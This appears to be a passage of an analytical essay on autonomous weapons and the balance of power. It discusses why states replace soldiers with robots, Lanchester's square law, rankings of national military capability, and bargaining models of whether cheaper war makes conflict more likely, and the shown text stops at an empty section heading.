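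Governments with insurgents at home had good reason to prefer soldiers. Lyall and Wilson argue in *Rage Against the Machines* that mechanisation after the First World War was the main reason states became less able to defeat insurgents. Vehicles were poor substitutes for soldiers in that task, though they made armies stronger against other armies.

How a state recruits soldiers may matter more than whether it is a democracy. Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, found that volunteer armies suffer far fewer casualties than conscript armies, and that democracies with volunteer armies suffer especially few. Governments may take more care of soldiers they have to attract, although better training could also explain the difference. The study also found that democracies will accept very heavy losses when an authoritarian state threatens their survival.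 The wish to avoid casualties should therefore encourage the use of robots most in distant wars that a government could choose not to fight.

### Rivals who buy first

A state content with its soldiers may still buy robots because its neighbour has them. Theorists call this the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in turn. Sechser and Saunders partly attributed the worldwide spread of armoured vehicles to this dilemma. Mechanised warfare also spread through imitation to Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East during the Cold War, as the great powers modelled their clients' armies on their own.

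Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect the same with military AI that makes lethal decisions on its own. They think Russia and China will feel compelled to build it for fear of an American lead, despite any doubts about letting machines make such decisions. They also urge the United States to lead in building it, and advice like this keeps such a race going. Speed adds to the pressure. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." If he is right, an army that requires human approval for each attack would have to drop that rule or reduce its chances of winning.

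The history of armoured vehicles also shows that such a trend can reverse. Choulis and colleagues, who extended the data to 2019, found that France, Canada, Italy, India and Israel had been reducing their vehicles per soldier after a build-up in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They suggest this was because war between states had come to seem less likely and fighting insurgents more important. The United States, Britain and China have increased theirs since 2017, as tensions among the great powers rose. States could similarly slow their purchases of robots if they felt safer, or if they needed soldiers who could talk to villagers in their next war.

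### Forces that cannot mutiny

Hill and Gerras argue that autonomous systems would also appeal to authoritarian governments because they give rulers more control and reduce dependence on troops who might challenge the regime. Severini adds that a mostly robotic army would remove the problems of draft-dodging and desertion.

The best numerical evidence comes from crewed vehicles. Choulis and colleagues compared mechanisation with coup attempts across 6,153 country-years (one country observed for one year), 155 of which had an attempt. In their model, the yearly probability of an attempt falls from 3.5 percent to 1.8 percent as mechanisation rises from zero to about the 75th percentile. The link remained when they controlled for wealth, type of government and military spending.

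Their explanation is that officers avoid coups that could turn into a battle within the army. Plotters have to recruit in secret and cannot be sure which units will join them. The more armour the other units have, the more dangerous it is to guess wrong. Tanks are also easy to see coming and hard to drive through a crowded city. During the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, civilians put up barricades against armoured columns, and the plotters gave up as the risk of bloodshed grew.

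This shows an effect of buying vehicles, which may not be why rulers bought them. It also may not carry over to autonomous weapons. Crewed tanks discourage a coup partly because plotters need many crews to cooperate and cannot count on them to do so. A handful of officers with access to a robot army's command system would need far fewer accomplices, so a ruler who no longer had to fear a mutiny by thousands of soldiers could instead face one by a few technicians.

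Fear of mutiny could plausibly lead states to replace soldiers in the future, but a shortage of soldiers better explains which states use robots now. Hill and Gerras name no government that has bought robots because it feared mutiny. If that fear were already driving purchases, Russia should be a leading buyer, since the Wagner mercenary group marched on Moscow in 2023. Yet Ukraine, which has the greater shortage of men, uses far more ground robots than Russia.

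### Jamming, batteries and repairs

Enemies can jam the radio links of remotely operated weapons, while fibre-optic cables avoid jamming but limit how far and how freely a machine can move, as Severini notes. Engineers are already using autonomy to get around these limits. Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can continue an attack after losing radio or satellite navigation signals, and Russia's V2U attack drones identify targets without an operator, according to Vision of Humanity. Jamming therefore looks like a temporary obstacle to replacing soldiers.

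Power and maintenance are likely to hold armies back for longer. An electric ground robot has to return to charge, or someone has to bring it a new battery under fire. Mud, cold and shell fragments damage it, and a person has to find and fix the fault. Better batteries and standard spare parts will help, but each improvement reduces the number of mechanics only a little. Severini expects people to move from combat into maintenance, training and technical development. For an army to become much smaller, robots would also have to do much of the repair work, and they are still clumsy. Stanford's AI Index found that AI-powered robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks, according to Vision of Humanity. Robots should improve, but repairing a damaged gearbox in a dark cellar is harder than doing most household chores.

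### Knowing what to shoot

The Saker Scout can identify 64 categories of military equipment. A tank in a field is much easier for software to recognise than a farmer with a shovel, a soldier trying to surrender or a friendly patrol in captured jackets. Enemies can also fool the software with decoys and camouflage, and will change them as soon as they stop working.

How much this slows an army depends partly on how many mistakes its government will accept. In Gaza, Israel's Lavender software flagged about 37,000 people as potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people still approved the strikes, but its use suggests that an army will not always wait for careful identification. But even a ruthless government wants to avoid hitting its own troops or wasting weapons on decoys such as plywood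 tanks.

Better software will probably remove much of the difficulty of identifying targets at sea, in the air and on empty ground, where most objects are either military or easy to tell apart. In towns, this difficulty may continue to slow the replacement of soldiers, because whether a man is an enemy can depend on his intentions, which cameras cannot detect.

### Soldiers who do not want machines

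Armies also resist machines that threaten established branches. In the United States, the infantry and cavalry refused to give men or money to a new Mechanized Force, and the army disbanded it in 1931. Tight budgets had made the rivalry worse, because buying tanks left less money for the other branches. The War Department reversed the decision to disband the force seven years later, as the US Army War College's *Modernization and Readiness Study* recounts.

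A seven-year delay is long for an army at war, but it is short compared with a change that may take decades. This kind of resistance seems temporary wherever a rival shows that the new weapons work. It may be weaker now, because the war in Ukraine has shown publicly that such weapons work, and many armies already have drone units with officers whose careers depend on them.

### Cheap soldiers

Governments have less reason to replace soldiers with machines where people are plentiful and poorly paid. Earlier work by Gartzke, cited by Choulis and colleagues, found that more populous countries spend their money on larger armies instead of equipment. A $30,000 ground robot costs about as much as four months' pay under Ukraine's new infantry contracts. In a country that paid its soldiers $300 a month, it would cost more than eight years' pay and would probably be wrecked long before then.

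Cheaper robots and rising wages would weaken the incentive to keep using low-paid soldiers. This incentive is probably already weakening in China, where the workforce is shrinking, but it could last for decades in populous countries that stay poor. Their governments might still buy strike drones, which can do things no number of riflemen can, and leave the guarding and carrying to soldiers.

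## What military power depends on when soldiers matter less

Countries with many low-paid soldiers have little reason to replace them, and they also score well on a measure of national power that political scientists have used for decades. The Composite Index of National Capability averages a country's share of the world total in six things: population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The first three, which make up half the score, are counts of people. The dataset behind the index, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022.

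One wrong count can badly distort the result. A typing error in an earlier version gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting it cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. According to Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026), the count covers troops ready for combat on 1 January of each year, so it excludes reservists.

Robots do not count toward the score either. If a country with 10 percent of the world's soldiers replaced half of them with machines without raising its military spending, its score would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, even if its army had become stronger.

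### The index without the counts of people

The table gives approximate percentage shares of the world total for four large countries. The 2025 steel figures come from worldsteel (2026), the steel producers' association, and the spending figures come from *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026), a chart by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The other columns are rounded estimates for recent years. An error of one or two percentage points in one of them would change a score by less than one point.

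| Country | Population | City dwellers | Soldiers | Energy | Steel | Military spending | Full index | Without the counts of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17 | 20 | 10 | 27 | 52 | 12 | 23 | 30 |
| United States | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 33 | 12 | 18 |
| India | 18 | 11 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Russia | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

When the counts of people are removed from the index, the scores of China and the United States rise, and India's falls by about a third. India's score is twice Russia's on the full index, but the two are almost level without those counts. Russia's score also rises, but by too little to mean much.

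China's first place depends on steel. An average of military spending and energy alone would put the United States ahead, at about 24 percent to China's 20. But steel output has become a poor guide to military power. Much of China's steel goes into buildings, and a small drone contains hardly any. Ukraine produced 7.4 million tonnes of steel in 2025, or 0.4 percent of the world total, yet it made nearly five million drones that year, according to Vision of Humanity.

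The political scientist Michael Beckley has proposed a different measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. A large population produces a lot but also consumes a lot, and a state can spend only what is left over on its army. If two countries have the same GDP, the one with fewer people therefore scores higher. For example, if both have a GDP of $2 trillion, a country of 50 million people would score four times as high as one of 200 million.

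Beckley's measure reverses the older index's ranking of the United States and China. At market exchange rates, the United States has a GDP of roughly $30 trillion and China one of roughly $19 trillion, which gives the United States a lead of about ten to one on Beckley's measure. Adjusting for China's lower prices cuts that lead to little more than two to one. The measure suits autonomous warfare better than the older index does because a large population doesn't in itself raise a country's score. But GDP also includes rents, haircuts and restaurant meals, so a country can be rich and still be unable to make drone motors.

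### Who holds the new inputs

An army of machines needs factories, motors, batteries, chips and electricity. It also needs software, computing power to develop it, and combat data to improve it. No country leads in all of these.

China is far ahead in manufacturing. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany, according to Vision of Humanity. In 2025 Chinese firms took close to 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots. Two of them, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. Armies have little use for humanoids yet, but humanoids use the same kinds of batteries, sensors and motors as military drones and robot boats.

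Some parts of drones and robots come almost entirely from China. It produces 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators (the parts that move a robot's joints), and most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Since 2025 it has tightened its export controls on rare earths, the minerals used to make the magnets. More than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals that China controls, which gives China leverage over other countries' arms makers.

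Ukraine offers the best evidence of what a country can produce under pressure. It made nearly five million drones in 2025, more than 13,000 a day, while accounting for 2.9 percent of the world's military spending. Most of the drones were small and expendable. China has not had to make military drones at that rate, so its civilian robot industry is only an indirect guide to what it could produce in a war.

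The United States leads in computing power. Companies train and run AI models on processors called GPUs, and the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. China was second with 15 percent. Governments can restrict sales of large clusters far more easily than sales of the chips inside drones, which are small and commercially available. Russia's V2U attack drones carry an American chip, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, despite Western sanctions.

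Countries are harder to rank on software. In 2024 American organisations produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three, according to Segal. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reported that the experts it consulted thought China "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance in AI, but expected it might do better at building existing technology into its weapons. The first prediction now looks too confident, since Stanford's AI Index found that the best Chinese models had essentially caught up with the best American ones, even though China had less than 5 percent of America's private investment. Such leads can change within months, and building a good language model is different from building software that can steer a vehicle through mud. Vision of Humanity still puts the United States ahead in autonomous driving because of Waymo and Tesla.

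Much of the American advantage in AI belongs to private companies. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. As autonomous weapons reduce a government's need for soldiers, it may therefore come to depend on the cooperation of a few companies. Segal thinks China has less of this problem because the Communist Party sets the direction and Chinese firms follow.

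Combat data is the hardest input to buy. Ukraine and Russia have recordings of real camouflaged vehicles, and their engineers can see which attacks failed. China has not fought a war since 1979, although Vision of Humanity suggests that it may learn from Russia's war through the Chinese parts and systems used there. The United States has collected data in Iran, where its forces used the Maven targeting software and carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Combat data also becomes less useful over time, for example when the enemy changes its decoys.

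World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026). The United States spent $954 billion, China an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion. These totals cover everything from pensions to warships, and the part that goes to autonomy is much harder to find. The Pentagon's contracts with the software company Palantir for Maven, a programme that finds targets, had reached a value of about $1.3 billion by May 2025, up 165 percent in a year. Even if the Pentagon had paid all of it in 2025, it would have been about 0.14 percent of American military spending. Maven is only one programme, and people approve the targets it finds, so these contracts are a poor measure of American spending on autonomous weapons.

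### Numbers against quality

Whether China's factories or America's software would matter more in a war depends partly on how far better machines can make up for smaller numbers. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple answer at the time of the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of machines on two sides, a the rate at which each of A's machines destroys B's, and b the rate at which each of B's destroys A's. Each side then loses machines in proportion to the number shooting at it:

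dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by 2aA and the second by 2bB gives both the same right-hand side, −2abAB. The quantities aA² and bB² therefore shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant. The side with the larger value at the start wins if both fight to the end. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is proportional to its quality and to the square of its numbers.

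If 1,000 machines fight 3,000 of equal quality, the larger force destroys all 1,000 and has √(3,000² − 1,000²), or about 2,828, machines left, a loss of only about 172. To break even, the smaller side needs machines nine times as good, because 9 × 1,000² equals 3,000². Machines that destroy enemies three times as quickly and are a third as easy to destroy would be nine times as good.

The square law applies when every machine can shoot at every enemy machine and survivors keep shooting. If a narrow valley lets only equal numbers meet at a time, a side outnumbered three to one needs machines only three times as good, rather than nine. The law also doesn't fit drones that explode on their targets, because each strikes only once. If 3,000 such drones hit their targets one time in ten, they score 300 hits, and 1,000 drones can match them by hitting three times in ten. The square law therefore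 probably overstates the value of numbers in a war like Ukraine's, where so many drones are single-use. It should fit robot boats or ground robots with guns better, because they can fire repeatedly.

Numbers also help less when a state has to divide its forces. If the 3,000 machines arrive separately in groups of 1,000, an opponent with 1,733 machines of equal quality can in theory defeat all three groups in turn. A great power with commitments on several continents may face this problem more often than a small state defending one border.

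### When one side's output grows faster

A small difference in growth rates can produce a numerical lead that is very hard to overcome under Lanchester's law. Suppose two states start with equal stocks of drones and equal yearly output, but state A doubles its output every 12 months and state B every 18 months.

| Years from the start | A's yearly output | B's yearly output | A's lead | Quality B needs under the square law |
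|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | equal |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 | 4 times |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 4 to 1 | 16 times |

After three years, A has doubled its output three times and B twice. The ratio of A's output to B's keeps doubling every three years for as long as both growth rates last. To keep up, B would have to improve its drones fourfold relative to A's every three years.

If the drones last only weeks, the same ratios apply to stocks, because each state has little besides what it recently made. Durable machines accumulate, so stocks of them also include those made in the early years, when the two states produced similar amounts. If both states started with no machines and kept everything they built, A would have about 1.6 times as many after three years and 2.8 times as many after six.

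New industries can grow faster than in this example, but not for long. Deliveries of ground robots to Ukraine's army doubled about every four months between 2024 and 2025, and the target for 2026 implied doubling about every seven months. Large industries such as steel grow much more slowly. China's steel output fell by 4.4 percent in 2025, and India's grew by 10.4 percent, which would double it in seven years. To gain a lead of four to one, a state would therefore have to outgrow its rival for years after the early fast growth ends.

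A late start does less harm than slow growth. If B also doubled its output every 12 months but began a year after A, A's lead would stay at two to one, and B could still catch up by copying A's methods and improving on them. A state with permanently slower growth would fall further behind each year.

### Robots that build robots

Growth in ordinary industries slows partly because they run short of workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who write about the effects of advanced AI, have argued that robots could remove this limit by building more robots and the factories that make them. Each new group of robots would then add to the workforce that builds the next.

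Suppose a country's robots, factories, mines and power stations together produce new equipment worth 50 percent of their own value each year, while 10 percent of the old equipment wears out. If all the new equipment is used to make more equipment, the stock grows by 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years. Better methods that raised output to 80 percent would cut the doubling time to about 16 months. Even at the slower rate, after six years the country would produce about six times as much as a rival whose industry started at the same size and grew by 5 percent a year.

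A country that had replaced its workers with robots could switch its factories to making weapons whenever it chose. Its rivals would have little time to respond, and a large population would not help them much unless they also had robots. This is the strongest reason to think that replacing workers, rather than soldiers, could decide the balance of power.

There are good reasons to doubt that such growth will come soon or run at full speed. Today's robots still fail at most everyday tasks, so they could not run a mine or repair a furnace. Mines, chip plants and power lines also take years to build, and extra robots would only partly shorten the time spent on geology, testing and land disputes.

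The part whose supply grows most slowly can also limit the output of robots. If the supply of magnets grew by 10 percent a year while the supply of every other part doubled, robot output would grow by only about 10 percent a year once the spare magnets ran out. Engineers could design motors that need fewer magnets, but a new design would bring new shortages. Self-expansion in one country also requires that country to control or buy a very long list of materials.

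Other states would also respond, perhaps by buying the robots, copying them or refusing to sell ore to the country that makes them. China now sells its robots abroad, and each one adds to another country's workforce. The first country would be more likely to gain a large lead if it kept its robots for itself, but it would then lose export income that could help pay for expansion.

### The case for small states

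Small, rich countries may gain the most from autonomous weapons, because they have had the money for larger armies but not the people. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, counted population among the components of national power and thought a country with many people aged 20 to 40 was stronger than one with mostly older people. In *The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Antebi argues that such weapons would let a state with a small or ageing population amass power with far fewer people. Automation in civilian industry would also help such a state, because the size of its workforce would no longer limit production.

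Israel has about 0.1 percent of the world's population but 1.7 percent of its military spending. South Korea has about 0.6 percent of the population, the same share of military spending as Israel, and 3.3 percent of steel production. If military power depended on money and industry, both countries would have several times as much of it as they would if it depended on population. India, with 18 percent of the population and 3.2 percent of the spending, would have much less.

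Such a country could afford many machines. South Korea spends about $49 billion a year on its military. A tenth of that would buy some 160,000 ground robots at the average Ukrainian price of $30,000. That is within the range Yuliia Trybushna thought Ukraine would need each year to replace most of its front-line positions, and Ukraine's front is several times longer than the border between the two Koreas. Korean robots would probably cost more, and the country would also need operators and mechanics. But it may need fewer operators over time. In one demonstration, one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones, according to Vision of Humanity.

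Designs also spread quickly. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and inspectors can look for. Pavel and colleagues point out that AI has no comparable chokepoint, since data and computing power are widely available and nobody can predict where the next advance will come from. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt them, and Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times. A small state can start with such a model and train it on pictures of its neighbour's tanks.

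Drone parts come largely from civilian markets. Manufacturers can use cameras, batteries and motors that companies already produce for phones, electric bicycles and hobby aircraft. Even under sanctions, Russia has obtained foreign chips. In Ukraine, an innovation at the front may give its owner an advantage for only a few weeks or months, according to the Khartiia Brigade's spokesman. If that holds elsewhere, a great power would have to keep inventing to stay ahead of smaller states that copy what works.

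On this view, replacing soldiers would spread military power more widely among rich countries and make the world harder to divide into spheres of control, especially if cheap drones also helped defenders more than attackers.

Ukraine, a middle-sized country with a small share of the world's industry, already makes drones by the million. But if population no longer limits the size of a military, rich great powers benefit too. The United States also has trouble finding enough recruits at times, and it spends about 19 times as much on its military as South Korea does. Small rich states would therefore gain mainly on large poor ones, and much less on the United States or China.

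Copying a design is also easier than producing it in quantity. A downloaded model costs almost nothing to duplicate, but every drone needs its own magnets and battery cells. Small states may therefore have good drones from the first day of a war but run out of them before a great power does, unless they have large stockpiles or allies with factories.

Poor countries would probably fall further behind rich ones in military power. Antebi expects this because courage and numbers would help less once machines fought faster than people can react. She thinks states and armed groups that can't afford good autonomous weapons might turn to terrorism or buy unreliable ones on the black market. Her two arguments are consistent if wealth and technical skill replace population as the main limit on power.

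The prospects of the richer small states depend on how good their software has to be. Segal doubts that middle powers such as Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states could catch up with the United States and China if the best models continue to need enormous computing power and also help to develop their successors. A drone doesn't need such a model to recognise a tank and can run on a commercial chip. Planning a campaign for a million machines, or finding weaknesses in an enemy's software faster than the enemy can repair them, might require the best models. So far, the drones that have done most of the damage in Ukraine have been cheap and controlled by people.

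## Whether cheaper fighting makes war more likely

A government that risks machines instead of soldiers may fight more often, unless its opponents concede because it can carry out its threats more easily. The political scientist James Fearon published a model of this kind of bargaining in 1995, and Gartzke based his theory of robot war on it.

### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute something they could divide, such as land or the income from a gas field. Its total value is 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A wins with probability p. The war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, as fractions of the value in dispute. On average, A can expect p − c_A from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share of the settlement, x, satisfies

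p − c_A < x < p + c_B

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the two sides' combined costs.

Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.15. A can expect 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 from fighting, and B can expect 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Every division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75 is better than war for both. If robots cut the cost to 0.05 for each side, A can expect 0.55 and B 0.35, and the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65.

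A and B can still avoid war by agreeing on 0.60, but the narrower range can upset an existing settlement. If A holds 0.50 today and war costs 0.15, A has no reason to fight, since it would expect only 0.45 from fighting. If war costs 0.05, A would expect 0.55, so it will demand at least that much. B does better to concede the extra 0.05 than to fight. A great power with robots might therefore gain more control over its neighbours through threats, without fighting more wars.

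Neighbours without robots would do worst. If only A's costs fall to 0.05, the range runs from 0.55 to 0.75. This removes the settlements that were best for B, but A would still prefer all the remaining ones to war.

Fearon gave little weight to disputes over things that can't be divided, because one side can usually pay the other to give up its claim. The United States settled control of the Philippines this way after its war with Spain in 1898. Shifts in power and bad estimates matter more to this question.

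### Rising powers and bad estimates

A state that is growing stronger may promise to respect today's settlement, but no court can enforce that promise, so its weakening rival may prefer to fight now. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Suppose B is building robots so fast that A expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.60 to 0.40. In a simplified version of the model, A compares what it can expect from fighting now with the best settlement it could get later.

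If war costs each side 0.05, A can expect 0.55 from fighting now. Later, B will concede at most 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, so A attacks. If war costs each side 0.15, fighting now brings A 0.45, while waiting could still bring it as much as 0.55. In this version, A attacks when the expected shift in power is larger than the bargaining range. The shift here is 0.20, and the range is 0.10 wide in the first case and 0.30 wide in the second.

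The simplified version leaves out immediate concessions B could make to buy time, which would make war less likely. It also assumes that A hopes for the best possible deal later; a more pessimistic government would attack sooner. Robots could worsen the commitment problem because they make war cheaper and because a fast-growing robot industry could shift the balance of power within a few years.

Low costs also leave less room for error. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 0.60, but A believes it is 0.70 and B believes it is 0.50. At costs of 0.05, A demands at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.55, so they cannot agree. At costs of 0.15, A will accept 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can agree. Such errors are likely with new weapons, because nobody has yet seen two large robot armies fight.

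However, cheaper fighting can also reduce errors about how much an opponent is willing to suffer. States often misjudge this, but their errors are smaller when war would cause little suffering on either side. Suppose A makes one final demand, knowing its own costs of fighting but not B's, which are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a known maximum. A larger demand gains A more if B gives in but makes B more likely to fight. The table shows A's best demand when its chance of winning is 0.60.

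| Who has robots | A's cost | B's possible cost | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.675 | 25% |
| A only | 0.05 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.725 | 42% |
| Both | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.625 | 25% |

If only B's costs are uncertain and C is their maximum, the chance of war is (1 − c_A/C)/2, so it depends only on the ratio of A's costs to B's maximum. Robots that cut both sides' costs by two thirds leave the chance at 25 percent. If only A has the robots, the chance rises to 42 percent, because A would lose less in a war and so risks making a larger demand.

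### Robots against people

Gartzke also begins with the case in which only one side has robots. He expects that side to use force more often, because its leaders need less political support when they are not risking soldiers. The American drone campaign in Pakistan fits this prediction. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) report in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that before 2008 the United States had never launched more than four strikes there in a year. It launched about 36 in 2008 and roughly 122 in 2010, although it was not a declared party to any war in Pakistan.

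The campaign does not show what would have happened without drones. The United States might have sent commandos or crewed aircraft against some of the same targets and left others alone. Leaders can also have reasons to hold back even when they risk none of their own soldiers. The strikes became less frequent after 2010, falling to 48 in 2012, as criticism of civilian deaths grew in Pakistan and Washington tightened its rules.

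Gartzke next considers resolve, meaning how much a state is willing to suffer for what it wants. A government that sends soldiers shows that it is prepared to lose some. If it sends robots, its enemy may conclude that it does not care enough to risk anything else, and hold out in the hope that it will leave. A war game gave this idea some support. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) drew lessons from the game about AI and deterrence. According to DefenceTalk, one lesson was that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but it adds that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment.

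A state with robots can also show resolve by stationing some soldiers where an attack would kill them, or by spending so much on a war that nobody doubts its interest. Showing resolve is therefore a serious problem mainly for a government that wants to fight without any sacrifice.

Gartzke expects one-sided wars to last longer as well. The weaker side avoids battles it would lose, hides in towns and waits for its enemy to tire. Insurgents did this in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Americans won the invasions quickly and then fought for years. But the insurgents could kill American soldiers, which gave the American government a reason to leave. Waiting may not work against an army of robots, because a government losing only machines could stay for decades.

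Gartzke argues that with no enemy soldiers in reach, the weaker side has to give up or attack something else, such as the stronger side's leaders, supply lines, allies or civilians. He expects some to give up, which would bring peace to some places while fighting spread to others. Those that fight on would have a strong reason to use terrorism. A small amount of harm may be enough to make the stronger side withdraw. His example is Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to pull out.

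The Somali example is weaker than it looks, because research cited by Walsh and Schulzke shows that American support for the mission was already falling before the battle in which the 18 died. Attacks on civilians can also have the opposite effect. Al-Qaeda's attacks in September 2001 led the United States to invade Afghanistan. A weak state might therefore be tempted to attack civilians but gain nothing by it. The temptation should also be smaller while robots need operators close to the front, as most of Ukraine's still do, because the enemy can attack the operators instead.

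If leaders expected terrorism at home, they would expect a robot war to do their own country more harm, and the bargaining range would widen again. Gartzke similarly says that costless wars tend not to remain costless. The risk of war is greatest when leaders count the soldiers they will save and overlook what a desperate enemy may do.

### Robots against robots

Gartzke argues that battles between robots can settle only minor disputes. A state buys robots because it can bear to lose them, and its rival can estimate fairly well what they are worth. Destroying them therefore reveals little about how much suffering the state would accept to achieve its aims. The loser can build more robots instead of making peace. The winner then has to destroy the loser's factories or attack something the loser values more, which Gartzke fears will often be the loser's people.

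He compares this with the Second World War, when Britain and the United States relied on heavy bombers, partly to avoid another trench war, and killed very large numbers of civilians. The comparison shows that democracies trying to spare their soldiers may accept mass killing of enemy civilians. But Germany still had millions of soldiers for the Allies to fight, so a lack of human targets on the battlefield cannot explain the bombing.

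Gartzke's argument also depends on robots being cheap compared with what the states are fighting over. A rich country would not surrender because it lost a few thousand ground robots, but it might if it lost a million machines and the factories that made them, especially if it could no longer pay for imports or keep its power stations running. Gartzke accepts that a society that loses its industry suffers badly, even if nobody dies.

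Gartzke's prediction of indecisive wars applies better to coercion than to conquest, because a conqueror does not need the loser's consent. He points out that Israel could have conquered the neighbours it defeated, but would then have had to administer large Arab populations. Because Israel limited its aims, its enemies could fight again. If robots made conquered people much cheaper to administer, winners might choose wider aims, and robot wars could become more decisive than he expects.

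### Whether the public minds less

The claim that robots free leaders to fight depends on voters objecting less to a war when their own soldiers are safe. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a survey experiment on Americans. Each participant read one of three versions of a mock news story, assigned at random, in which the United States planned to attack al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The researchers chose the camps because they were a realistic target that few Americans knew much about. The drone version stated that no American personnel would be at risk. Across their experiments, both Democrats and Republicans preferred drone strikes to ground troops.

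Walsh later helped to challenge this result. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) points out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts in which ground troops would be in unusual danger, so earlier participants may have treated the weapon as a clue about the conflict. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States used drones or troops. Support for the attack no longer differed between drones and troops.

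RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, also found that robots had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention in a hypothetical scenario. Moral arguments influenced their support most. Together, the two studies make it doubtful that reducing the risk to soldiers will by itself make the public much more supportive of war.

Leaders may still act as though voters will not tolerate casualties. Walsh and Schulzke cite research showing that American officials widely believe this, even though the evidence is mixed. A president who believes it might use robots to start a war that he would have avoided if he had to send soldiers, whether or not the belief is correct.

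Deaths on the other side can also affect public support for a war. In an earlier experiment by Walsh, described by Lawfare, participants read about either a drone strike with no American or civilian deaths or an attack with one of three drawbacks: about 25 American military casualties, civilian deaths or a likely failure. The results suggested that civilian deaths might affect support more than American military casualties. A robot war that killed many civilians could therefore be unpopular even if the attacking country lost no soldiers.

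Except for the dissertation, these experiments concerned remotely operated drones. The public may be less willing to accept autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that support for autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people thought these weapons made more mistakes than those with human operators. If autonomous weapons proved accurate, much of the opposition might fade.

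The RAND dissertation also includes a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving a state's chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. In Fearon's model, a better chance of winning shifts the range without narrowing it. If A's chance rose from 0.60 to 0.70 while costs stayed at 0.15, the range would rise to 0.55 to 0.85. War would become likely if B failed to notice the change and kept offering A less than 0.55.

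### Fewer deaths in each war, but more wars

Even if autonomous weapons reduced the deaths in each war, they could increase total deaths by making wars more frequent. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, under the generous assumption that the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. If machines halved the deaths in an average war, total deaths would rise once wars became more than twice as frequent.

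They expect strong states to attack weak ones more readily, because fewer of their soldiers would die and their governments would face less opposition at home. Between equally strong states, they expect more small clashes, any of which could grow into a larger war. Like Gartzke, they think weaker states would turn to terrorism and assassination. They also worry that fewer people on the battlefield would mean fewer witnesses, making it easier to hide war crimes from the public and even from a country's own leaders.

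The drone campaign in Pakistan shows how deaths from small attacks add up. Walsh and Schulzke cite estimates by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 421 strikes from 2004 onwards killed between 2,476 and 3,989 people, or roughly six to nine per strike. A ground offensive might have killed more, so these deaths support the argument only if the United States would have done much less without drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give reasons to expect more wars but do not measure how many more, and their conclusion depends on that number.

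### When someone shoots down a machine

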